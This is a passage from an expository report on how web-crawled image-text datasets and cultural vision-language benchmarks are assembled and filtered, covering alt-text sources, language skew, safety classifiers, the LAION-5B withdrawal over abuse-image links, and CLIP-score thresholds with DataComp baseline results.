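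Van Miltenburg sorts such guesses, which he calls unwarranted inferences, into six kinds:

- **Activity:** a conversation becomes a talk about job performance.
- **Ethnicity:** dark-skinned people become "African-American" wherever the picture was taken.
- **Event:** people sitting in a gym are "watching a game".
- **Goal:** a man fastens a climbing harness "in order to have some fun".
- **Relation:** an adult near a child becomes a parent.
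- **Status or occupation:** a man in a workshop becomes a graphic designer.

He gives examples of each but no counts, so the list shows that these guesses occur, not how often.

He also counted how often writers mention a baby's ethnicity. He went through all 697 images with the word "baby" in a caption and sorted the babies by hand. The last column below is calculated from his counts and leaves out two captions about a "white baby stroller".

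| Babies | Images | Images where at least one caption mentions ethnicity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% |

There are few marked images, and one person did the sorting by eye. In the Asian group, he also counted captions that mention the mother's ethnicity instead of the baby's. Still, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as seven of 102 against five of 504. Writers seem to treat white as the default and mention ethnicity mainly when a baby differs from it.

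Van Miltenburg and colleagues found the American workers' habit in the Dutch and German captions too, where writers called someone white only to contrast them with another person in the picture. They also describe Chinese captions in which writers called a woman "middle-aged" where English writers had called her "Asian", and a Japanese project whose workers kept describing COCO's photographs as "foreign".

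These captions are the test's correct answers, so a model can score better by making the same guesses as the writers. Van Miltenburg doesn't want to remove all the guesses, because cleaned captions would be less like real human descriptions, and a system that has to understand people needs to know what they tend to assume. He asks researchers to accept that the captions mix facts with expectations. A developer who uses Flickr30k to test a captioning system can at least read the reference captions for pictures of people before trusting a small difference in scores.

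### Test sets built for wider coverage

Several teams have changed one or more of these steps to cover more of the world. Dollar Street contains 38,479 images of stoves, beds, toothbrushes and other household objects, taken by photographers working for the Gapminder foundation. Each image comes with the household's income, so researchers can compare rich and poor homes within a country as well as between countries. No one collected the images by keyword search, so the dataset can include stoves that don't look like the top search results for "stove".

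For GeoDE, researchers paid people in six regions to photograph objects from a fixed list of 40 types, which produced 61,940 images. The contributors know what they photographed, so the labels don't depend on a distant worker recognizing the object. But the researchers chose the list before collecting the images, so GeoDE shows how familiar types of object vary between regions and leaves out objects that exist in only one region.

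For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose a new list of concepts, then chose the images, and then wrote statements about pairs of images. A model must judge whether each statement is true or false. This approach most directly addresses the problem of building categories from an English database. But it also lets a few people decide what represents their language, and Swahili, for example, has speakers in several countries with different customs.

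XM3600 has 3,600 photographs, 100 for each of 36 languages, taken in places where people speak that language. Native speakers wrote the captions from scratch instead of translating them. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) reproduces part of their instructions. Annotators were to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend, and they could make reasonable assumptions, such as calling a group "families" because it seems to include both adults and children. Van Miltenburg would count that as an unwarranted inference about relations, so differences between XM3600 and a stricter caption set may come partly from the instructions.

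For CVQA, contributors who know the culture supplied pictures and wrote about 10,000 questions covering 30 countries. *CUS-QA* (2025), which introduces another set of questions about local knowledge, notes that CVQA is multiple-choice. This format makes scoring easy and avoids VQA's problem with objects that have two names, but a model can sometimes guess the right answer or rule out the wrong ones.

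Among the sets from 2025 and 2026, ALM-Bench has the widest coverage. According to *CUS-QA*, it covers cultural elements from 73 countries, with questions in both local languages and English and in several formats, including open-ended ones. SEA-VL VQA is smaller but a better model for how to write and check questions. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes it as having about 1,100 questions in nine Southeast Asian languages. One native speaker wrote each question and two others reviewed it. The street organ example also had three people per item, but here all three are likely to know the object.

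The rules for SEA-VL VQA also show how a local test can present a culture too narrowly. Writers had to ask about culturally important things such as traditional clothing, food, religious practices or architecture, and needed a clear reason to ask a question that didn't reflect the region. These rules keep out questions that would fit a picture from anywhere, but also much of ordinary life in Bangkok or Manila, where people work in offices and wear T-shirts. Manea and Libovický (2025), in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, warn that showing a region only through traditional imagery can reduce it to a stereotype.

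*IndicVisionBench* (2025) combines volunteers' photographs with web images to cover a single country, India. The volunteers, who included some of the researchers, contributed their own photographs, and reviewers discarded any they didn't consider culturally specific to India, leaving 615. Because some states and topics had few pictures, experts then searched Google for freely licensed ones, aiming for about 100 per state or territory. The benchmark has far better coverage within a country than most global sets. But the added images were limited to what Google's search returned, and a model helped write the questions.

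*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) generates its images instead of searching for photographs. It started with 500 question templates about everyday life in different regions, kept the 313 about things that a picture can show, and used a model to generate 4,916 images to go with the answers. This method is cheap and can supply images for every combination of question and region. But an image generator trained on few pictures of a region may draw its food or clothing incorrectly, and the test would then penalize a model for failing to recognize an inaccurate image.

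| Set | Coverage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 63 countries | Household objects only; about 610 images per country on average, with many from the same home |
| GeoDE | Six regions | 40 object types chosen in advance; about 260 images per type and region on average |
| MaRVL | Five languages | A few speakers choose what represents each language |
| XM3600 | 36 languages | 100 images per language, however many countries speak it |
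| CVQA | 30 countries | About 330 questions per country on average; multiple-choice |
| ALM-Bench | 73 countries | More than half of the world's countries are missing |
| SEA-VL VQA | Nine languages | About 120 questions per language; little about ordinary modern life |

Small numbers of images per country make accuracy estimates imprecise. If a model gets 70% of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points, even if the questions are a fair sample. A five-point gap between two countries could easily be due to chance. Pictures from the same home are also less informative than the same number from different homes, because they share rooms, lighting and household income.

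### Translating English questions or writing local ones

The cheapest way to test a model in another language is to translate an English test. Manea and Libovický reviewed 23 multilingual benchmarks and found that two-thirds use translation. The advantage of translation is that the images and the meaning of the questions stay the same. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in English and 60% in Tamil, the language is the likely cause of the gap, provided the translations are good.

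But a translated test keeps the original workers' choices and their failures to recognize what a picture shows. A perfect Dutch translation of "an unusual looking vehicle" is still a poor caption for a street organ. American writers also knew things that Dutch and German writers didn't. Three of five recognized a picture of "tailgating", a meal in a stadium's parking lot, which neither Dutch nor German has a word for.

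A middle option is to keep the images and have local people write new text. *STAIR Captions* (2017) collected five Japanese captions for each of COCO's 164,062 images, and a model trained on them wrote better Japanese captions than a system that generated English captions and then translated them. This fixes the language, but the photographs are still COCO's, so a Japanese model tested on them has to describe many scenes that Japanese workers considered foreign.

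Writing local questions about local pictures solves both problems but is harder to do. Van Miltenburg and colleagues needed 116 days to collect 10,070 usable Dutch captions from 72 workers, and had to remove another 60 workers for bad submissions. Some of these had apparently used Google Translate, which would have brought translation back in unnoticed. The captions cost only $821.40, so the main obstacle was the small number of Dutch workers on the platform, and smaller languages have even fewer.

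Scores on local tests are also harder to compare across languages. Manea and Libovický point out that scores on sets such as MaRVL and XM3600 are never directly comparable, because each language has different pictures and texts. A model that scores 60% on the Swahili part and 70% on the Turkish part may be worse at Swahili, or the Swahili questions may be harder. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a set of 2,400 questions about 540 videos from 18 places, includes a stage in which people take the test. Human scores give a separate estimate of how hard each part is.

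CVQA and ALM-Bench let developers separate the two causes because their questions about local content are in both the local language and English. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions about Indonesian pictures correctly in Indonesian and 65% in English. The pictures are identical, so the 15-point gap comes from the language or the translation. If the model also scores 85% on English questions about British pictures, the 20-point gap between the two English scores comes from what the pictures show or how hard the questions are. A developer who wants to know whether a filter removed too many Indonesian images should look at this second gap, since better Indonesian text alone won't teach a model to recognize an object it has never seen.

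## From web crawl to candidate pool

A photograph can enter a web-crawl dataset only if a crawler has archived its page, the page gives it alt-text, and the image still downloads. These requirements apply before any quality scoring and already favor some websites, languages and subjects over others.

### What Common Crawl archives

LAION-5B and CommonPool both start from Common Crawl, which has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. Schuhmann and colleagues put a recent snapshot at around 3 billion pages and 300 terabytes. Each snapshot is a sample of the web that favors sites with close links to many others, so a small site that few others link to may contribute only a handful of pages. The crawler doesn't log in to anything, so it can't reach private albums or much of social media.

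Site owners can also use robots.txt to ask Common Crawl not to crawl their sites. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), a yearly survey of how websites are built, found that 3.5% of these files on desktop sites named Common Crawl's bot, up from 2.7% the year before. A file that names a bot usually restricts it, but it can also grant access. This increase came too late to affect LAION-5B, but it will affect datasets that use newer snapshots.

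Curators work from Common Crawl's metadata files, which list the image tags on each page, rather than from whole pages. An image tag tells a browser where to find a picture, and its optional "alt" attribute holds the alt-text. The curators' software copies the picture's web address and alt-text and ignores the headline, the article and any caption under the picture. A newspaper photograph with a caption but no alt-text therefore never becomes a candidate.

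Wang and colleagues also used page titles as text for WebLI-100B, their set of 100 billion image-text pairs. Nearly every page has a title (98.5% of mobile pages, according to Web Almanac), but the title describes the whole page, which may contain dozens of different pictures.

### Who writes alt-text, and why

*Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of LAION-5B, shows that many people write alt-text for reasons other than helping screen reader users. Three websites supplied about 6% of the dataset.

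| Site | Pairs in LAION-5B | Where the alt-text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 155 million | Users, because the site turns alt-text into captions |
| Shopify | 140 million | Shop owners, who want to rank well in search results |
| SlidePlayer | 72 million | Apparently software, which copies text from uploaded slides |

Shops have a commercial reason to write alt-text, which search engines can use to identify their products. One shop's alt-text, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", includes both the product and the brand. Someone posting a family photograph has no such reason to write any. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites a study of 9.2 million tweets in which only 0.1% had alt-text.

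Estimates of how many images have alt-text depend on the sample. Buschek and Thorp put it at under 40% for the web as a whole. Alt-text is more common on the home pages of the million most popular sites, which the accessibility organization WebAIM tests every year. WebAIM (2019) found no alt-text on 33.6% of images there, and WebAIM (2025) found none on 18.5%. LAION-400M drew on pages crawled between 2014 and 2021, so the 2019 figure describes its sources better. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) reports that over half of home pages still have missing alt-text, so progress has been slow by that measure.

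Some alt-text is useless for training. In 2019, 16.8% of it was a file name, a word such as "image", or a repetition of nearby text. The 2025 report first gave 13.4%, and a later copy of the WebAIM page gives 11%. WebAIM doesn't count an empty alt attribute as missing, because web designers use one to tell screen readers to skip a decorative picture, but a crawler still gets no text from it. Web Almanac counts empty attributes separately and finds them on 15% of the images on the median mobile page, and on at least 90% on one page in ten.

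WebAIM's data doesn't show whether shops write better or worse alt-text than other sites. In 2025, shopping sites averaged 71 accessibility errors per home page, the most of any category, against 51 overall. But these counts include problems such as low-contrast text and unlabeled forms, and pages with more items have more chances for errors.

Shops may supply more candidates mainly because they publish so many pictures. Suppose a shop has 1,000 photographs and a local newspaper has 100, and both write alt-text for 60% of them. The shop supplies 600 candidates and the newspaper 60. If the newspaper has no one assigned to write alt-text and covers only 20% of its photographs, it supplies 20 candidates, and the ratio rises from 10:1 to 30:1.

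WebAIM's comparisons also suggest that well-resourced sites have fewer errors. Home pages on the US government's .gov domain averaged 20 errors, compared with 40 for English-language pages, 85 for Russian ones and 86 for Korean ones. If alt-text follows the same pattern, a crawl loses more images from Russian and Korean pages than from English ones before anyone applies a language rule.

### Which languages the raw web contains

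Wang and colleagues report the share of pages in WebLI-100B for each of 35 languages. The dataset gives a good picture of the language mix before quality filtering, although Wang and colleagues did remove harmful images and personal information.

| Language | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| English | 35.4% |
| Japanese | 8.8% |
| Spanish | 8.2% |
| Russian | 7.0% |
| Chinese | 3.5% |
| Indonesian | 3.2% |
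| Finnish | 0.30% |
| Hindi | 0.27% |
| Bengali | 0.11% |
| Swahili | 0.046% |
| Telugu | 0.036% |
| Maori | 0.001% |

Finnish has a larger share than Hindi, although Hindi has roughly a hundred times as many speakers. Everything outside the 35 languages totals less than 5%. Buschek and Thorp report a higher figure for English in Common Crawl, where it is the main language of about 45% of websites, but the two figures count different things in different crawls.

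These shares don't translate directly into places. Many people in India write online in English, so their photographs count toward the English total.

Software can also get the language wrong, especially for short texts. LAION-5B's curators used Google's CLD3 program to sort alt-texts into English, other languages and undetected. The undetected group was mostly names of products and places. CLD3 labeled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, more than 100 for every speaker of the language. Buschek and Thorp looked at a set of these and found that most were in English or some other language. LAION used a different CLIP model and a lower threshold for non-English text, so the mislabeled English captions went through the wrong filter.

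Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the language declared in each page's code. DataComp applied no language rule to CommonPool.

### Conceptual Captions and filtering by rule

Before CLIP, curators needed other ways to find alt-text that matched its image. Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of about 3 million pairs, used explicit rules, which Birhane and colleagues quote from the original paper. An image stage, which included pornography detectors, discarded more than 65% of the candidates. A text stage checked grammar, sentiment and profanity. The curators then compared the text with labels that a vision model predicted for each image, and discarded 60% of the remaining pairs. At most 14% of candidates could therefore survive (0.35 × 0.40), even before counting those the text stage removed.

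With such rules, a curator can see why a pair failed. But the label comparison can only match things the vision model has labels for. A correct caption about a street organ could fail because the model had labels for "truck" and "wagon" but not "street organ".

The rules also kept the dataset small. Google researchers later relaxed them to get 12 million pairs, and the ALIGN team dropped most of them to get 1.8 billion. Birhane and colleagues criticize the underlying belief that enough data makes up for noise. LAION's curators took a middle course, applying a few simple rules and then using CLIP to check that the images and text matched.

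### LAION-5B and CommonPool step by step

The two datasets start from the same archive but differ at almost every later step.

| Step | LAION-5B | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated links | Drop repeated web addresses | Drop repeated combinations of address and text |
| Language | Sort into three groups | No rule |
| Size | Drop texts under 5 characters and files under 5 KB | No stated minimum; shrink images to at most 512 pixels a side |
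| Copies of test images | No removal step | Remove near-copies |
| Sexually explicit images | Keep and tag, unless apparently illegal | Remove |
| Offensive text | Keep | Remove |
| Faces | Leave visible | Blur during download |
| CLIP filtering | Before release | Left to users |
| Pairs released | 5.85 billion | 12.8 billion |

The two totals in the last row come from different stages. LAION-5B's total is what remained after CLIP filtering, while CommonPool's is the size of the unfiltered pool.

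LAION's figure of about 50 billion images before CLIP filtering is plausible given its equipment. About 300 small cloud computers each processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that speed, 50 billion links would take 116 to 174 days, which roughly fits the five months from September 2021 to January 2022.

Only some of the losses in building CommonPool were random. The DataComp team shuffled the 88 billion pairs it had found in files from 2014 to November 2022 before trying to download 40 billion of them, so this selection shouldn't have favored any kind of image. But only 42% of the downloads worked. The failures were concentrated among dead links, so pictures from closed websites are probably rarer in CommonPool than in the archive. Safety filters and the removal of test images then eliminated another 3.7 billion pairs, and the team randomly selected 12.8 billion of those that remained.

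#### Size and length rules

LAION's minimum caption length of five characters mostly removes fragments in English, but it may remove complete captions in Japanese. The Japanese name for Mount Fuji, 富士山, has three characters. If the software counted each written character as one, it dropped photographs of the mountain with only that name as a caption, but the English caption "Mount Fuji" was long enough to pass.

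DataComp tested similar rules on a pool of 128 million pairs, requiring English text, a minimum text length and a minimum image size. Training on the 30 million pairs that remained raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 22.6%. With ten times as much training, however, the same rules lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 31.7%, probably because the model kept seeing the same 30 million pairs while the unfiltered pool still had new material.

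#### Duplicates

Neither dataset's rule for repeated links involves comparing the pictures. A manufacturer's photograph that appears in fifty online shops can enter the pool fifty times because it has a different web address in each shop. This gives shops a further advantage over a site whose pictures appear nowhere else.

When the DataComp team compared images to find copies, its most cautious setting removed about a fifth of the pool of 128 million image-text pairs. Training without these copies raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 19.5%, but removing them made little difference when the team also applied CLIP filtering.

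#### Copies of test images

DataComp removed near-copies of test images using a detector that catches copies that are cropped, recolored or covered with text. The detector flagged 2.8% of the downloaded images, or about 470 million.

That number is surprisingly high. The test sets contain about 700,000 images, so if every removed image were a real copy, each test image would have an average of 670 copies on the web. Some probably do have that many, but the detector likely also removed many images that only looked similar. In the team's trial, nine in ten flagged images were real copies. The share is probably lower on the open web, because real copies are much rarer there than in a collection made for testing copy detectors.

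### Safety filters make two kinds of error

A safety filter can keep harmful material or remove acceptable material. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

LAION's curators tried to remove illegal images but only tagged other sexual or disturbing content, so that researchers could study it and users could decide what to exclude. Their classifier flagged 3% of the images as explicit. DataComp's curators retrained a version of this classifier and used it to delete images.

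The retrained classifier labeled 97.4% of a set of test images correctly, but many of the images it removes could still be acceptable. Suppose it makes both kinds of error 2.6% of the time, and that 3% of web images are explicit. In a million images, it would catch 29,220 of the 30,000 explicit ones and miss 780. It would also flag 25,220 of the 970,000 acceptable ones, so nearly half of the images it removed would be acceptable.

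DataComp actually used a more cautious threshold than this. In a sample of 40,000 images, its filter flagged 14.4%, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%. Google's detector had therefore passed at least three-quarters of the images that DataComp's filter flagged. Google's detector makes mistakes too, but the DataComp team looked at images that it had rated "racy" but not placed in its stricter category, and found that they were harmless or suggestive without being explicit.

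Raising the threshold from the team's choice of 0.1 to 0.3 would have halved the share of flagged images to 7.2%. If the sample is typical, the chosen threshold removed about 2.4 billion of the 16.8 billion downloaded images. The explicit-image filter would then account for most of the 3.7 billion losses at this stage, far more than the text filter or the removal of test images.

For text, the DataComp team used Detoxify, a language model that scores comments for insults, threats, obscenity and four other categories. They discarded every pair whose text scored above 0.1 in any category. General toxicity was the most common category, flagged in 3.6% of captions. Here too, the threshold matters a lot. Lowering it to 0.01 would have increased the share of captions flagged as obscene from 0.8% to 33.4%.

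The team noticed that Detoxify performed poorly on acronyms, innuendo and text in several languages. Errors of both kinds may therefore be more common outside English. Text in some languages also contains more harmful material to begin with. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of CCAligned, a set of translated texts from Common Crawl, which found that over 10% of the content in each of 11 languages was pornographic.

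Blurring faces protects people's privacy without removing the image-text pair. In a sample of 3,293 images, DataComp's face detector missed at least one clearly visible face in about 9% of the images that had any. In one comparison, blurring lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 28.7% to 28.2%. DataComp warns that blurring could matter more for models that generate pictures of people.

### What audits found in LAION

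In 2021, Birhane and colleagues audited LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed ordinary words into LAION's search page and often got pornography, especially for words that describe women or ethnic groups. "Aunty", "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and "Nigerian" all returned it. The search software might have been partly responsible for these results, so they also checked the dataset itself. For three words, they counted how many of the matching image-text pairs had a term such as "porn", "sex", "hot" or "adult" in the text or web address.

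| Word in caption | Matching pairs | Share with an explicit term | Share of those that LAION had tagged as unlikely to be explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 79% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 59% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 38% |

The exact percentages are unreliable because "hot" and "adult" have many innocent uses. If the check also matched parts of words, it would have counted every web address that contains "photo". Birhane and colleagues write that a real filter would need much better methods. But the pornography in their search results shows that the problem was real.

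LAION's tags were also based only on the image. The audit found many harmless pictures paired with offensive text, and an image classifier would correctly label those pictures harmless. Birhane and colleagues conclude that a filter needs to examine both the image and the text, as the Conceptual Captions filters did.

Their 2023 audit found a higher rate of hateful text in LAION-2B-en than in the smaller LAION-400M. This suggests that collecting more data doesn't dilute harmful text, though the two datasets also used different CLIP thresholds.

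### The withdrawal and return of LAION-5B

On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 working links to images that were, or probably were, child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day. In its first statement, LAION described its filters as "rigorous" (LAION, 2023). It later accepted that current filters alone can't reliably keep such material out (LAION, 2024).

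LAION's classifier had rated the great majority of these images as more than 99% likely to be unsafe, but the curators used that score to tag images rather than remove them. The separate filter for illegal content missed them.

Two child protection organizations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped LAION clean the dataset by supplying over 16 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images and links. LAION had computed fingerprints for its own images in early 2023, so it could compare the lists without opening any images. With further fingerprints from Thiel, it found and removed 2,236 matching links, including the original 1,008. LAION estimates that most of the other 1,228 no longer worked.

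LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says that it refutes claims of many thousands of such links. This is true only for material that its partners already knew about. Altered copies of known images could also have been missed, because resizing or re-saving an image changes its fingerprint.

In August 2024, LAION released the corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. For the "research" version, it also removed 65 million pairs that scored above 0.95 on the explicit-image classifier and had suspicious keywords in the text. That is about 29,000 pairs for every link that matched a fingerprint. For the "research-safe" version, LAION used a threshold of 0.45 to remove most explicit content, which deleted 176 million pairs.

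The second purpose of removing so much other material is to hide the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images among tens of millions of other deletions, where they are very hard to find. People who hold an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with Re-LAION and delete whatever is missing from the new version. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, that comparison would have produced a list of them.

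LAION says the lowest classifier score among the identified images was 0.95, but its timeline mentions 92 that scored lower. It also gives Re-LAION's size as 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than LAION-5B. The cuts it describes explain at most 176 million of the missing pairs, so an auditor should record the reason for the rest as unknown.

LAION now distributes Re-LAION instead of LAION-5B and asks anyone who still has the original to switch. Researchers can get both versions of Re-LAION through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, after giving their affiliation and agreeing to use the data for research.

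Correcting a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw models that can still produce abuse images. Runway ML removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the same week Re-LAION came out.

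## How CLIP filtering decides which images survive

CLIP filtering discarded about nine in ten of LAION-5B's candidates with a rule that takes only four steps:

1. Turn the image into a vector x with CLIP's image encoder.
2. Turn the alt-text into a vector y with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Compute the CLIP score, the cosine similarity of x and y.
4. Keep the pair if the score reaches the threshold, and drop it otherwise.

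CLIP filtering handles each image-caption pair separately, without checking whether the same image has a better caption elsewhere or whether the dataset already has many similar images. Curators only have to choose a CLIP model and a threshold.

| Dataset | CLIP model | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | Score of at least 0.3 |
| LAION-5B, English | ViT-B/32 | Score of at least 0.28 |
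| LAION-5B, all other text | Multilingual ViT-B/32 | Score of at least 0.26 |
| DataComp, smaller model | ViT-B/32 | Top 30%, which means above 0.281 |
| DataComp, larger model | ViT-L/14 | Top 30%, which means above 0.243 |

The model names describe the image encoder. B stands for base and L for large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the encoder cuts each image into.

In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) say only that they chose the 0.3 threshold "based on human inspections", and the choice of 0.28 is hardly better documented. LAION's filtering rules still matter because the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the LAION datasets as the most common choice for people who want to replicate CLIP.

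DataComp keeps a fixed share of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, rather than every pair above a fixed score, so its threshold depends on the rest of the pool. Adding a billion badly captioned pairs would lower the threshold, and some pairs that had failed would pass.

### What a score of 0.27 means

LAION's language labels can decide whether an image survives, because the threshold is 0.26 for text labeled Spanish and 0.28 for text labeled English. A photograph of a bakery with the alt-text "Panadería La Esperanza, Oaxaca" and a score of 0.27 would be kept if the software labeled the text as Spanish, but dropped if it mislabeled this short text as English.

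In practice the score would probably change as well, because the language label also determines which model computes it. Scores from different models aren't comparable. The DataComp team scored its pool with two CLIP models and worked out which threshold would keep a given share of the pairs:

| Share of pool kept | ViT-B/32 threshold | ViT-L/14 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
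| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

A score of 0.27 from ViT-L/14 puts a pair in the top 20%. The same score from ViT-B/32 leaves it outside the top 30%.

Two CLIP models can be equally good at matching pictures with texts and still produce different ranges of scores. This is because training compares the scores within a batch, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. In the earlier toy example, "dog" scored 0.96 and "cat" 0.80, which gave "dog" a probability of 91%. Scores of 0.36 and 0.20 would also give 91%, because only the difference of 0.16 matters.

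LAION's threshold of 0.26 for other languages therefore isn't necessarily more lenient than its threshold of 0.28 for English. To find out, an auditor would need the share of pairs that passed in each language, but LAION didn't save the pairs that failed.

Many pairs also score close to the threshold. Raising the ViT-B/32 threshold from 0.281 to 0.300 reduces the share of pairs kept from 30% to 20%, so a tenth of the pool scores between those two values.

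### Why an accurate caption can score low

A high score means CLIP's training data linked this kind of picture with this kind of text. Several kinds of accurate captions get low scores.

Some captions are in languages that were rare in CLIP's training data. According to Hong and colleagues, its training texts were in English. A Bengali caption may describe a picture perfectly, but the text encoder was barely trained on Bengali. LAION used a multilingual model for such captions, while DataComp's CLIP baseline used the English-trained model for all captions.

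A correct caption can also score low because it describes an object that CLIP rarely saw in training. If the training data contained few pictures of street organs, the image encoder may give a photograph of one an embedding close to those of trucks and wagons. The correct caption could then score lower than "a yellow truck".

Local names cause a similar problem because they are concentrated in captions that local people wrote. *WAON* (2025), which presents a Japanese image-text dataset, compares three samples of 10 million Japanese captions, two taken from the web and one translated from English. The names of the Japanese items in its tests appeared 5 to 12 times as often in the native captions as in the translated ones. The translations were fluent, but the pages and pictures behind them were mostly Western. A filter that favors English captions is therefore likely to remove many local names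 along with the captions in other languages, and translating the remaining captions won't restore those names.

Finally, a caption may add to a picture instead of describing it. A photograph of a tent might be captioned "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", and a newspaper caption may give a person's name and the reason for a ceremony. Such text is useful to people, but much of what it says isn't visible in the image.

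In their 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues compared CLIP's scores for different captions of the same image. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins in her orange suit, a caption that called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, and one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. Only the second would have passed LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3. For an official portrait of Barack Obama, a caption calling him a former president scored below the threshold, while one repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya scored above it.

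These two examples show that a false caption can score higher than a true one, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers wrote the captions themselves. The astronaut test also changes several things at once. The sexist caption mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, both visible in the picture, which may have raised its score. Changing only "astronaut" to "housewife" would be a cleaner test. In the same audit, several reasonably accurate descriptions of sample pictures from CLIP's own demonstration also scored below 0.3, a result that may matter more for ordinary data.

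A single score for an image-caption pair can't show which words in the caption match the image. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) notes that many filters, including much newer ones, still give each pair one overall score. Its method replaces individual phrases in a caption and uses the results to choose which pairs to keep.

### When the picture contains its own caption

CLIP can read to some extent, so an image-caption pair can score well because the caption's words appear in the image. The simplest case is a book cover with its title as alt-text. Slides from SlidePlayer are probably another, since their alt-text seems to copy the words on them.

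*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B-en and found text in 54.6% of them. In about a third of all the images, at least one caption word also appeared in the picture.

They painted over the text and ran CLIP again to measure how much it affected the score. Painting over part of a picture can lower its score even when no text is removed, so they also painted over similar areas in random positions.

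| Version of the image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Images with no text | 0.322 |
| Images with text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| Same images, random areas painted over | 0.326 |
| Same images, all text painted over | 0.297 |

Removing the text lowered the mean score by 0.029 compared with the random version, which is a large effect when so many pairs score near the filter's threshold. An English pair that scored 0.30 with its text would score about 0.27 without it, so LAION would have dropped it. Some images, though, scored higher without their text.

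In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand. In 20.7% of them, printed text was the only thing in the picture that matched the caption. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the picture matched. Deleting every image with matching text would therefore throw away many useful photographs, such as one of a wine bottle with a label.

T-MARS covers the text in each image with the average color of the surrounding pixels, computes the CLIP score of the covered image, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The model then trains on the original images of the remaining pairs. On a sample of 64 million LAION pairs, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 20.4% to 25.8%, while keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 20.1%.

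The improvement is good evidence that filtering by ordinary CLIP scores keeps many pairs of little use for recognizing objects. A developer who wants a model to read signs or documents might prefer to keep those pairs. The problem could grow if people use newer models as filters, because Lin and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B-en responded to printed text even more strongly than OpenAI's original.

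### How DataComp compares filters

Before DataComp, it was hard to compare filters because teams also changed the model, the amount of training and the source of the data. In DataComp, Gadre and colleagues fixed everything except the choice of image-text pairs. Participants in the filtering track choose pairs from CommonPool, and a second track lets them bring in data from elsewhere.

The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs, each with a fixed model and training budget. One training run takes about 4 hours on a single graphics processor at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 processors at the largest. Participants may use ImageNet's category names and training images to choose their pairs, but they may not use the test images.

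The budget fixes how many pairs the model trains on, counting repeats. At the largest scale, that is 12.8 billion. If a filter keeps 3.8 billion pairs, the model goes through them about 3.4 times, and if it keeps 1.4 billion, about nine times. A stricter filter therefore means more repetition and less new material. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores worked best in this trade-off. That share suits DataComp's budgets and tests, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the web has good captions.

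Of the 38 tests, 35 are classification tasks and three are retrieval tasks, in which the model matches pictures with texts. The classification tasks range from flowers and traffic signs to satellite images and tumor tissue. Seven of the 38 are ImageNet or variations on it. Only Dollar Street and GeoDE were built to test performance across household incomes and world regions, so a filter that lowered a model's score by 10 points on both would lower its average by only about 0.5 points. On five tasks, every model did little better than guessing.

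The team's simple filters, or baselines, produced these results with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| English, with minimum text and image sizes | 298 million | 51.6% | 48.0% | 45.8% |
| Caption contains an ImageNet category name | 317 million | 56.1% | 35.2% | 46.6% |
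| Image resembles ImageNet images | 293 million | 57.2% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| LAION's English rule | 130 million | 55.3% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score (ViT-L/14) | 384 million | 57.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
| Top 30%, and resembles ImageNet images | 140 million | 63.1% | 49.8% | 53.7% |

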